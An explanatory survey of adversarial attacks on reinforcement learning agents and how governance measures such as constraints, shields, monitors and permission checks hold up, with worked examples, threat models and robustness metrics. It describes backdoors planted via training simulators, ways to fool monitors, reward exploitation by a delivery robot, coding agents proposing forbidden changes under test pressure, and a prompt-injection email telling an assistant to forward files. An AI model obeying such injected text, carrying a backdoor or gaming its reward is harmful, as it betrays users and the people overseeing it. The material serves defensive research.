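# Adversarial robustness of reinforcement learning agents and how governance measures affect it

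## Reinforcement learning agents and the measures that govern them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and video games, control robots and drive cars, and they also use it in training the language models that now carry out tasks on computers. An agent's adversarial robustness is how well it maintains its performance or stays within its limits when someone deliberately tampers with what it sees, does or learns from. Many agents also operate under governance measures, which are rules, limits and checks on what they may do. Most of these measures are designed to guard against accidents and misbehaviour in general, and whether they also help against an attacker depends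 on the measure and the attack.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a hospital uses a small wheeled robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. The robot is not allowed in the corridor outside the operating theatres.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and speed, its battery charge, and the people and trolleys nearby. The robot has no direct access to the state, only to an observation, which here consists of camera images, distance readings from a laser scanner and an estimate of its own position. An action is a command to the motors. After each action the state changes and the robot receives a reward, for example 10 points for a completed delivery and a small deduction for every second on the way. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and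 training adjusts the network's weights.

Training aims at the return, the total reward over an episode (one delivery run, for instance), often with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a delivery worth 10 points a hundred steps ahead adds about 3.7 points to the return. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. A spot just outside the ward door has a high value even though the robot has earned nothing there yet.

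So far the reward does not depend on the forbidden corridor, so a well-trained robot will go through it if that is the shortest route. The designer could deduct points for entering, but if the detour lowers the return by 3 points and the penalty is 2, the policy with the highest return still goes through the corridor. Researchers therefore often keep a second running total, called the cost, which counts breaches separately from reward.

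### Why an agent is a different target from an image classifier

Much of the research on attacks grew out of work on image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. Researchers found that changes too slight for people to notice could make the network choose a wrong label. The network labels each picture separately, so an error on one has no effect on the next.

An agent's errors affect what it observes next. If a doctored camera image makes a robot turn left instead of right, the next image shows a different corridor, and every later decision starts from there. The robot may act sensibly for the rest of the run and still end up in the wrong place. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, that the effect of an attack may take several steps to appear, which makes attacks harder to design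 and evaluate.

Early experiments on Atari video games established that the weakness of classifiers carries over to agents. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained agents on four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three different learning algorithms. They then altered each image on its way to the policy, using a cheap method from the classifier literature:

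η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the image and J measures how far the network's output departs from the action it would otherwise rank highest. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases J, and the attacker shifts each pixel by ε in that direction. With ε = 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attack in many cases cut the agent's score by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable agents, though those trained with deep Q-networks (DQN) tended to be affected most. Alterations computed on a different network trained for the same game also worked, though less well, so the attacker did not need access to the target network.

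A change of 0.001 is too small to survive in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so this part of the experiment assumes an attacker who can alter the values passed from the screen to the network. Someone who can only put stickers on a hospital wall is in a weaker position. However, Huang and colleagues also tried changing a few pixels by a large amount, which did more damage for the same total change. In one Pong example, this amounted to drawing a fake ball below the real one.

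Huang and colleagues attacked at every time step. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, regarded that as wasteful and easy to detect. In an episode of L steps an attacker can choose among 2ᴸ patterns of attacking and waiting, more than a million for an episode of only 20 steps, and most moments matter little. When the ball in Pong is far from the paddle, a wrong move costs nothing. Their attack therefore waits for moments at which the policy strongly prefers one action over another:

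c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. The attacker strikes only when c(s) reaches a chosen threshold. Over five games, attacks on a quarter of the time steps reduced the score as much, on average, as attacks on all of them. Other attackers go by value. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes a method that strikes only when the estimated value of the current state exceeds a threshold, which for the delivery robot would mean waiting until the medicine has almost arrived.

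Lin and colleagues also tested a more targeted attack, which aimed to lead the agent to a state chosen by the attacker. They trained a model to predict future frames of the game, used it to plan a sequence of actions towards the target state, and then altered successive images so that the agent would take those actions. In three of the five games, this worked more than 70% of the time for targets up to 40 steps away. It worked less well in the two games with several randomly moving enemies, where the predictions were less accurate. The hospital should worry about this sort of attack, since the harm lies in where the robot goes rather than in lost points.

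More recent work suggests how much timing matters. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, attacked simulated robots whose agents carry a learned memory of the scene from one frame to the next. Their score averages performance over several attack strengths, with 1 as the maximum. On four control tasks, the agent that resisted best overall scored 0.58 when they attacked every frame, 0.75 when they attacked only the first half of the episode and 0.81 when they attacked only the second half. Early attacks may do more harm because they corrupt the agent's memory or because more of the episode remains to be affected, and the comparison does not separate these explanations. When Zhang and colleagues attacked every fourth frame on a fixed schedule, the same agent scored 0.94, hardly worse than under random noise. Lin and colleagues attacked the same share of time steps but chose which ones,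 and their attack was as effective as attacking every step. The agents and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but it seems hard to judge how much protection a limit on attack frequency gives without also knowing how well the attacker can time the attacks.

### Kinds of governance measure

None of the agents in these experiments had any outside check on them. A governance measure is a rule, limit or check on what an agent may do, in training or while it runs, or a duty on those who build or use it. Measures act at different points, and where a measure acts largely determines what an attacker has to get past.

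Constraints act during training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out the usual formulation, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays below a limit d. The hospital robot would incur one unit of cost for each second in the forbidden corridor. Researchers often test such methods in similar simulated navigation tasks. In the tasks used in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent must reach a goal while avoiding hazardous regions, in episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25. A limit above zero allows some breaches. The agent generally detects hazards through distance readings in its observation, so tampering with those readings also corrupts its knowledge of where the hazards are. After training, the constraint affects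 the agent's behavior only through the tendencies the policy has learned, and no component checks individual actions against it.

A shield or safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and checks each action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define an action's risk as the probability of ending in an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. In an example from their software, the shield looks 15 steps ahead and allows only actions with a risk of at most 5%. On the robot, it would either remove the turn into the corridor from the list of available actions, or let the policy choose and replace a bad choice with an action such as braking. An early paper on the technique, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), stresses that the shield does not depend on the inner workings of the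 learning algorithm. But it does need to know the current state and have at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates, with justified bounds on their error, among a filter's requirements.

Monitors watch the running system and intervene when some condition is met. They overlap with filters, and *Physical AI* treats a filter as a monitor combined with a mechanism for replacing actions. But a typical monitor temporarily replaces the whole controller rather than single actions. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a pendulum and a small rover. A learned controller is in control by default, and when the monitor detects danger, it hands control to a simpler, safer controller until the danger has passed. The hospital's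 version might stop the robot whenever it comes within a metre of the theatre corridor. Nesti and colleagues run the monitor and the backup controller in an isolated part of the computer, so an attacker who breaks into the software around the neural network does not automatically gain access to them.

Permission checks and human approval apply more to an agent's requests than to its movements. The robot may have to ask the building's door system to unlock a door, and the system checks a list of doors this robot may open. A nurse may have to approve a request to open a cabinet of controlled drugs. These measures are most common for agents built on language models, which act by calling software tools. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026), for example, describes a method that intercepts an agent's tool calls and limits which tools it can use for a given task.

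Finally, some measures place duties on the people and firms behind the agent. The hospital might require the robot's supplier to test it against tampering, keep logs and report incidents. The European Union's AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, also belong to this level. These duties affect robustness only indirectly, through the tests and technical measures people adopt in response, so their effect is hard to isolate. They are also not yet well connected to the rules that govern the agent itself. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes governance rules for AI agents but leaves mapping them to these two frameworks, and testing them under attack, to future work.

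Robustness training does not belong on this list, although it often appears beside it. It aims to make the policy itself resist attacks, for example by showing the robot doctored images in training until it drives properly in spite of them. Wu and colleagues give the general objective as

max over π of min over δ of J(π, δ)

which means finding the policy π with the best expected return J under the worst disturbance δ from some permitted set. This objective places no limit on what the agent may do. If the reward favours the short cut past the operating theatres, a robot with perfect robustness training will take the short cut every time, and an attacker will be unable to stop it.

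### Three effects that a measure can have

A measure may make an agent harder to attack, so that an attacker succeeds less often in making the policy choose the wrong action, or needs more effort to do so. It may reduce the harm that follows when the policy does choose wrongly. Or it may improve behaviour only when nobody attacks. The central question about any measure is which of these it does, since it can do one without the others.

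The table gives invented figures for 100 deliveries without an attack and 100 with one. The attacker has put up printed patterns that confuse the robot's camera.

| Robot | Enters the corridor, no attack | Policy chooses to enter, under attack | Enters the corridor, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Constraint in training, policy as easy to fool as before | 0 | 60 | 60 |
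| Constraint in training, policy now keeps well away from the entrance | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Shield that takes its position from radio beacons | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Shield that takes its position from the camera | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Without an attacker, all four protected robots look equally good. Under attack, the two constraints give different results because the robot trained under one of them happened to learn a wider margin, and no one could have seen this from the cost figures in training. The two shields apply the same rule and differ only in where their information comes from. The beacon shield completely contains the damage, but the policy is exactly as easy to fool as before, and an attacker who also learned to interfere with the beacons would bring the result back to 60.

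To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to record both what the agent proposes and what it finally does. *Governed Individuation* (2026) does this for language-model agents that work on programming tasks under pressure to pass a test. It counts forbidden proposals before they reach a gate and, separately, the forbidden changes that go through. By design, the proposal rate is the same with and without the gate, so the gate can reduce the second count only by blocking changes the agent still proposes. The pressure comes from the task rather than an attacker, but the same two counts would work in an attack experiment.

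Blocking actions can also stop an agent from completing its tasks. In the tests of *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots, the system with explicit governance had the best governance score but completed only 69.6% of its tasks. A hospital robot that never leaves the pharmacy will stay out of a forbidden corridor, but it can't do any work elsewhere. An attacker who can make a monitor wrongly register the robot as always next to the operating theatres can keep it standing still all day, and a study that counts only breaches would record this as a success.

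### Language-model agents

The same vocabulary partly fits agents built on language models. Developers first train the model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward good answers and completed tasks. The observation is the text in front of the model, the action is the next piece of text or a tool call, and the reward may come from human ratings, another model or an automatic test. However, reinforcement learning is only one part of the training, and several things the robot results depend on are missing or different.

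In the image experiments, the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, but text has no equally natural limit. In prompt injection, an attacker writes whole sentences into a web page or email that the agent will read, and the harm comes from what the sentences mean rather than from any small distortion. Shields of the kind Pranger and Könighofer describe require a finite model of the environment, with a risk for every action in every state. Such a model is possible for a hospital floor but hardly for an office computer with an internet connection. Even within one project, results can change a lot between an artificial setting and real use. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, the main score of the learned permission policy was a perfect 1.0 in a synthetic training environment and 0.557 in real sessions.

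Some design lessons plausibly carry over. The check in *Governed Individuation* classifies a change by the file it touches and ignores any harmless-sounding label the agent may have attached, much as the beacon shield ignores the camera. But a success rate measured on a simulated robot is weak evidence of how often such a check would hold on a language-model agent, which has to be tested by attacking that agent.

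## What counts as an attack on an agent

The attacks described so far, on agents that play Atari games or control simulated robots, all altered what the agent saw. An attacker can also tamper with an agent's actions, rewards, surroundings or training. Any of these changes counts as an attack if someone intends it to make the agent behave badly.

### Where an attack can enter

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits each time step into four moments: the environment enters a state, the agent receives an observation, the environment receives the agent's action, and the agent receives a reward. An attacker who sits between the agent and the environment can change the state, observation, action or reward.

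Three of the four kinds of attack can be compared in a small test case. An agent has 20 steps to cross a 10-by-10 grid from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 point for each step on which it enters or stays in the goal cell, and loses 20 points each time it enters a lava cell. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best possible score is 3. The attacker can act only in two unguarded areas towards the other two corners, and the agent's usual route passes through one of them. By giving the agent false observations, the attacker led it into lava and lowered its score to −100. Replacing the agent's actions did more damage, lowering the score to −160. Moving the agent to another cell did the least damage, lowering the score only to 0, even though it looks like the greatest power of the three. The agent never reached the goal, but it could see where it really was and left any lava at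 once.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* gives driving examples of attacks on an agent's actions and on its environment's dynamics. In the first, a car decides to steer at an angle α, but the wheels turn by α + ε. In the second, the attacker changes the speed of the surrounding vehicles as the car starts to change lanes.

Some attacks on the environment need no access to the running agent. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) tests one in the cooking game Overcooked, where a single policy controls two characters who make and serve soup. Before the game starts, the attacker makes up to three small changes that a player could have made, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. On one kitchen layout, the attack reduced the average score from 399.5 to 5.0.

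Rewards matter to an agent only while it is learning, so tampering with them is usually an attack on training. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a chatbot that learns from its users' reactions. If hostile users answer a friendly remark with anger, the chatbot learns to stop making it. In their model the attacker adds an amount δ to each reward, and δ must stay between −Δ and Δ. For Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state, they proved that the attack cannot succeed in the long run if Δ is below

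Δ₁ = (1 − γ) · g / 2

where γ is the discount factor and g is the smallest gap, over all states, between the value of the best action and that of the next best. With γ = 0.9 and a gap of 1, this gives 0.05. They also proved that a large enough Δ lets the attacker impose a policy of its choice. If the action it wants is worth 1 less than the best one, 0.95 is enough. Between 0.05 and 0.95, these results do not settle who wins. An attacker who watches the agent's value table and adjusts each change accordingly can also succeed much faster than one who follows a fixed rule, though this takes larger changes and works only for a small number of target states.

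Attacks on training can also leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the agent observes a particular trigger. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, planted one through the simulator used to train the agent. At a small share of training steps, the tampered simulator adds the trigger to the observation. If the agent responds with the action the attacker wants, the simulation continues normally. If it responds with any other action, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps, which lowers the return in most tasks. The agent therefore learns to take the attacker's chosen action when it observes the trigger, and the attacker never has to see or change a reward.

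When the trigger appeared in 1% of training steps, three kinds of simulated robot took the attacker's action in 92.4% to 98.5% of triggered states. Without the trigger, they performed almost normally. One scored 1,628, against 1,736 for an agent trained in a clean simulator, and the other two did no worse than their clean counterparts. The trigger in these tests was an artificial flag added to the observation, which makes the attack look easier than it would be in a real building. Rathbun and colleagues also used triggers visible to a depth camera, which succeeded 92.3% and 93.2% of the time in simulation, and then transferred the policies to physical robots. One robot accelerated into another at a crossing, and one turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball it was carrying. The hardware evidence is mostly demonstrations, so it shows that the attack can work on real machines but not how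 often it does.

A backdoor trigger can be a printable pattern, as in the attack on a real wheeled robot in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), or a sequence of moves by an opponent, as in an earlier attack described in *Plan2Cleanse* (2026). A backdoor can also undo a constraint. The simulated agent in *PNAct* (2025) avoids hazards on its way to a goal until the trigger appears, and then goes into them. The attacker does not always need access to training. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) covers attacks that enter through a software component or after training, so any list of entry points is probably incomplete.

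Finally, the attacker may be another participant in the agent's environment. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots that beat their opponents by lying on the ground in odd positions.

### The four parts of a threat model

Whether an agent withstands an attack depends on what the attacker can do, so researchers describe the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget in a threat model.

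McMahan and colleagues define the attacker's goal with a separate reward function, g(s, a, r), which depends on the state, the agent's action and the agent's reward. Setting g = −r describes an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible. Setting g to 1 whenever the agent takes a chosen action, and to 0 otherwise, describes an attacker who wants to steer the agent towards that action. An attacker can achieve the second goal without doing as much damage as possible. For example, a thief who diverts the hospital's delivery robot to the wrong ward may not mind if it then completes ten other deliveries.

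The attacker's knowledge can range from full details of the policy's network (a white-box setting) to only what the agent does (a black-box setting). The attacker's access determines where it can interfere, and its budget limits how much it can change, how often, and how conspicuously.

| Attack | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Ma and colleagues | Impose a chosen policy | Environment, learning method and current value table | Every reward in training | Change of at most Δ per reward |
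| Rathbun and colleagues | Chosen action on a trigger, normal behaviour otherwise | Nothing about the task or rewards | The training simulator | Trigger at 1% of steps or fewer |
| Wang and Liu | Make the agent depart from its usual actions | The policy network | The kitchen before the game starts | Three small changes |
| Gleave and colleagues | Win the game | The victim's actions, but not its network | The attacker's own body | Whatever the game's physics allow |

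The budgets, such as three onions, 1% of training steps and a reward change of 0.05, have no common unit, so a claim that one agent is more robust than another holds only for a particular threat model. An agent can do well under one threat model and badly under another. Wang and Liu tested a method that trains agents to resist small changes to their inputs. On the layout mentioned above, the resulting agent scored 287.6 with nothing moved and 51.1 when the attacker placed objects.

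### False observations as a decision problem

If a car plans its route by GPS and its reported position is a few metres off, it may steer into a wall, because the error changes the car's decision but not the wall's location. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) modelled this situation mathematically in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*.

The state-adversarial Markov decision process extends the Markov decision process, the usual model of a reinforcement learning problem. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities p and a discount factor γ, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state-adversarial version adds a perturbation set B(s) for each state s, which contains all the states that the adversary may show the agent in place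 of s. Often these are all the states within some distance ε of s. If the adversary could show the agent any state, the problem could become trivial.

Each time step then runs as follows:

1. The world is in state s.
2. The adversary picks a state ν(s) from B(s) and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent draws an action a from π(· | ν(s)), its policy for the state it has been shown.
4. The world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward R(s, a, s′). Both depend on the true state s.

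The model assumes that the adversary follows a fixed rule and looks only at the current state. Now take a fixed policy π and let Ṽ(s) be the return it can expect from state s against the strongest such adversary. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)]

The square bracket on the right contains the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, where the adversary acts again. The sum over s′ averages this over the possible next states, and the sum over a averages over the agent's possible actions. The minimum represents the adversary's choice of the false state ŝ that makes the result lowest. The false state appears only in the policy π, while p and R contain the true state s.

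The equation has exactly one solution. You can reach it from any guess for Ṽ by applying the right-hand side repeatedly, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. For a small problem and a known policy, you can therefore compute the worst case exactly.

### An example with three states

Zhang, Chen and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an example that has three states in a ring. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next. Moving on earns 1 point in state 1, staying earns 1 point in states 2 and 3, and all other actions earn nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show the agent any state in place of the true one.

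Without an adversary, the best policy is to move on from state 1 and then stay in state 2 forever. It earns a point at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary can reduce this return to 0 by showing state 1 as state 2, so that the agent stays where it should move, and by showing states 2 and 3 as state 1, so that the agent moves where it should stay. A policy that chooses between moving and staying with equal probability in every state earns half a point per step on average, for a return of 50. The adversary cannot lower this return, because the policy ignores what the agent sees.

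| Policy | Return without attack, from states 1, 2, 3 | Return under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Toss a coin everywhere | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

Of the eight deterministic policies, the six that stay in some states and move in others all earn 0 under attack. "Always stay" does better than the coin from states 2 and 3 but earns nothing from state 1, and "always move" does worse than the coin from every state. So no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin from every starting state, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process there is always a deterministic policy that matches or beats a random one from every starting state.

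There may also be no optimal policy, if "optimal" means at least as good as every other policy from every state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always stay there. To earn anything from state 1, it must sometimes move when it sees state 1. But then the adversary will show it state 1 while it is in state 2 or 3, and the agent will sometimes leave.

This result applies to policies that react only to the current observation, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that policies with memory, or a different definition of optimality, might avoid the problem. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) changes the definition for a version with several agents. Instead of requiring the best value in every state, it looks for the highest worst-case expected value over states, and proves that some policy achieves this. In the three-state example,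 if the agent is equally likely to start in each state, "always stay" averages about 67 and the coin 50, so the two can be ranked despite the conflict between states.

### How much an attack can cost

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also bounded the loss that any permitted adversary can cause:

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|

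V(s) is the policy's return without an attack, so the left side is the greatest loss from any starting state. D is the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities for the true state and for the false one. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if no action is possible in both cases. A policy therefore cannot lose much if its behaviour barely changes under any permitted false observation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues developed a training method that penalises such changes.

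The constant α can be very large, though. In the three-state example it is about 19,800, while no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative there only if the attack shifts the action probabilities by less than about 0.005. The coin-tossing policy meets this condition, with a shift of zero, but only because it ignores its observations, which halves the return it could have had. The same problem can arise in training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* warns that the agent may end up choosing all actions with equal probability if the permitted disturbances are too broad.

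### The attacker as a learner

To prove these results, Zhang, Chen and colleagues treated the adversary as a second agent. Its actions are the false states it can show the other agent, and its reward is the negative of the other agent's reward. As long as the policy under attack stays fixed, it is part of the adversary's environment, so finding the best attack becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

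McMahan and colleagues extended this to attacks on any combination of states, observations, actions and rewards. They split each time step into four moments and let the attacker act at each one. The attacker only has to remember what has happened so far in the current step. Its discount factor is γ^(1/4), so four of its moves discount the future as much as one step of the original problem. An attacker who knows the environment and the policy can compute the best attack in time polynomial in the size of the problem, although attacks on rewards also require the number of possible rewards to be finite. An attacker who knows neither can learn the best attack with standard methods by interacting with the agent.

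The defender's task is harder because it has to choose a policy knowing that the attacker will then pick the best response to it. If the attacker can falsify observations, the agent no longer knows which state it is in, and in general the best defence depends on everything it has seen. McMahan and colleagues proved that finding even an approximately optimal defence in this case is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

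If the agent always sees the true state and the episode has a fixed length, they show that the problem becomes tractable again. The defender can work backwards from the last step. For each state, it calculates how the attacker would respond to each possible action, then picks the action that leads to the best outcome. In the lava grid, the defended policy passes between the two unguarded areas and still scores 3 under the strongest attack, because the defender knew where the attacker could act and a safe route of the same length happened to exist.

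This gives some theoretical support for basing a shield on information the attacker can't alter. But the result requires the agent to see the whole state correctly, so protecting one sensor is not enough for the guarantee to hold. "Polynomial" can also be misleading, because it means polynomial in the number of states, and a single 84 by 84 greyscale image can take 256⁷⁰⁵⁶ different values. In practice, attackers train neural networks to find good attacks, and usually nobody can tell how much more damage the best attack would do.

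### Attackers who only act in a shared world

An attacker can seldom edit a self-driving car's camera images. Gleave (2020) points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that other drivers can influence what the camera sees, but can't add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. Gleave and colleagues therefore asked whether an attacker could succeed just by behaving in a certain way in front of the agent.

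Gleave and colleagues used two-player games between simulated robots, including a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling and a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. Other researchers had already trained the victims for at least 680 million time steps by having them play against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues kept each victim's policy fixed and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. The adversary received a reward only for winning. They argue that a fixed victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it.

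In the runner game, a normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the best adversary won 86% without ever standing up. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues built a masked runner that always saw its opponent in a typical starting position. Masking raised the normal blocker's win rate to 78%, but the masked runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. This is strong evidence that the adversary wins through what the runner sees rather than by getting in its way.

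The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a player who falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other victims it won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. Victims with simpler, four-legged bodies were also harder to attack, perhaps because the adversary had fewer joints it could use to influence what they saw.

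Retraining a victim against its adversary protected it from that adversary. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained victim, they found a new adversary that won by tripping the victim. Similar methods have since beaten strong Go programs.

### Noise, changed environments and other hard cases

A faulty sensor can produce the same false reading as an attacker. The equation for Ṽ does not include intent, and because it takes the minimum over B(s), random errors within B(s) cannot reduce the agent's average return more than the strongest adversary can. A guarantee against attack therefore also covers noise of the same size, but good performance under noise is only weak evidence of robustness to attack.

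Experiments can separate the effect of an attacker's choices from the effect of unfamiliar conditions by comparing a chosen change with a random one under the same budget. In the kitchen layout where the attacker reduced the score from 399.5 to 5.0, Wang and Liu found that placing objects at random reduced it to 36.1. Random changes thus account for about 92% of the loss, and the main problem is that the agent can't cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. In the runner game, opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so the adversary's success depends almost entirely on how it chose its movements. In the penalty shoot-out, such opponents won as much as 30% to 50% of the time, so part of the adversary's success probably comes from unfamiliarity.

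A floor that happens to be more slippery than the one in the simulator is a shift, but it is an attack if someone oiled it to make the robot crash. Robust Markov decision processes cover both cases by letting an adversary pick the transition probabilities from a permitted set, while the agent sees the true state. This model suits slippery floors better than false GPS readings, because a false reading does harm only if it changes the agent's decision, while a change in the dynamics affects what happens next whatever the agent decides. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that even with two states and two actions, there is a problem of this kind in which every optimal policy that stays the same over time contains irrational probabilities.

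An agent that exploits its own reward is not under attack, because nobody has tampered with anything. Suppose the hospital robot earns its 10 points whenever its tray registers that a parcel has left, and it learns to tip parcels onto the floor outside the pharmacy. This policy achieves a high return, and it might keep that return under every attack in a threat model and so count as highly robust. Results on reward tampering still have some bearing on such cases, because the lower threshold of Zhang, Ma and colleagues, Δ₁, holds for any sequence of changes within the limit, whether or not someone chose them. If the recorded rewards differ from the intended ones by less than Δ₁, Q-learning will still learn the intended policy, but an error of 10 points per parcel is likely to be far above that threshold.

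Hostile text is the hardest case to fit into these models, because text has no natural equivalent of the limit ε on pixels. An example is an email that tells an assistant built on a language model to forward the user's files to a stranger. But the definition of an attack doesn't require a distance. Gleave and colleagues adopt a broader definition from earlier work, under which an adversarial example is any input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The permitted sets of McMahan and colleagues can also contain anything the attacker is able to do, and Wang and Liu count objects instead.

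For the email assistant, one could specify that the attacker may send one message of up to 2,000 characters but may not change the user's request or the developer's instructions. This defines the perturbation set clearly, but the set is far too large to search exhaustively. The bound on losses is also uninformative if a single message in the set makes the model switch to a completely different action, because D then equals 1 and the bound allows any loss. Tests can find messages that work but can't establish that none exists.

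The email really is in the inbox and the assistant reads it correctly, so it also isn't a false observation in the sense of Zhang, Chen and colleagues. In this respect the attacker is closer to the robot lying on the ground or the saboteur in the kitchen. The same sentence may be an attack when it comes from a stranger but a legitimate request from the user, so a threat model for such agents also has to specify whose instructions they should follow.

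## How robustness is measured

After specifying what the attacker can do (the threat model), researchers run the agent with and without the attack and compare the results. They express this comparison as a number in several ways, and the choice of metric can change which of two agents looks more robust.

### Seven common measures

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Return under attack | Average return while the attack runs | How much the agent earned without the attack |
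| Drop in return | Return without the attack minus return under it | Whether the agent was any good; a poor agent has little to lose |
| Share of return kept | Return under attack divided by return without it | The same, and it fails when returns can be zero or negative |
| Cost under attack | Average cost per attacked episode | Whether the agent still does its job |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal | How much harm each success does, and any harm outside the stated goal |
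| Smallest successful perturbation | Lowest ε at which an attack reaches its goal | What happens at larger ε |
| Worst result across several attacks | Lowest return, or highest cost, under any attack tried | Attacks that nobody tried |

Suppose an attack lowers an unprotected agent's return from 1,000 to 400, and a protected agent's return from 700 to 400.

| Agent | No attack | Under attack | Drop | Share kept |
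|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Protected | 700 | 400 | 300 | 57% |

The protection halves the drop in return and raises the share kept, but both agents get a return of 400 under attack. If attacks occur in a fraction q of episodes, the unprotected agent averages 1,000 − 600q and the protected one 700 − 300q, so the unprotected agent is ahead unless every episode is under attack, when they tie. The protection improves two of the scores only by lowering the return without an attack. It might still be worth having if it also prevents constraint breaches, but return figures don't measure those.

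The share of return an agent keeps also depends on where the scoring scale starts. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. An agent that falls from 21 to 0 has kept 0% of its return, although it has lost only half of what it could lose. If 21 points were added to every score, the same agent would have kept 50%.

Evaluators need to measure cost separately from return because an attack can raise cost without lowering return, for example by sending the hospital robot along the forbidden short cut. An attacker may prefer this kind of harm because it is harder to notice. Evaluators also can't rely on cost alone, because a robot that never moves incurs none.

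### Between the strongest attack and the certificate

The last two rows of the first table depend on which attacks the experimenter tried. A defender would like to know the worst-case return, which is the lowest average return that any permitted attack can cause. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains that nobody can normally compute this for a neural network, because finding the worst perturbations is NP-hard and the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

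A tested attack is one of the permitted attacks, so its result can't be lower than the worst case. It gives an upper limit, and a better attack may push that limit down. This has happened repeatedly. Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and found it much stronger than earlier attacks on the same kind of observations. A certificate, by contrast, is a proved limit on the harm, so it bounds the worst-case return from below. For an agent with a return of 1,000, the two might look like this:

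```
0         200       400                           1000
|---------|=========|-----------------------------|
          |         |                             no attack
          |         strongest attack found
          certificate
```

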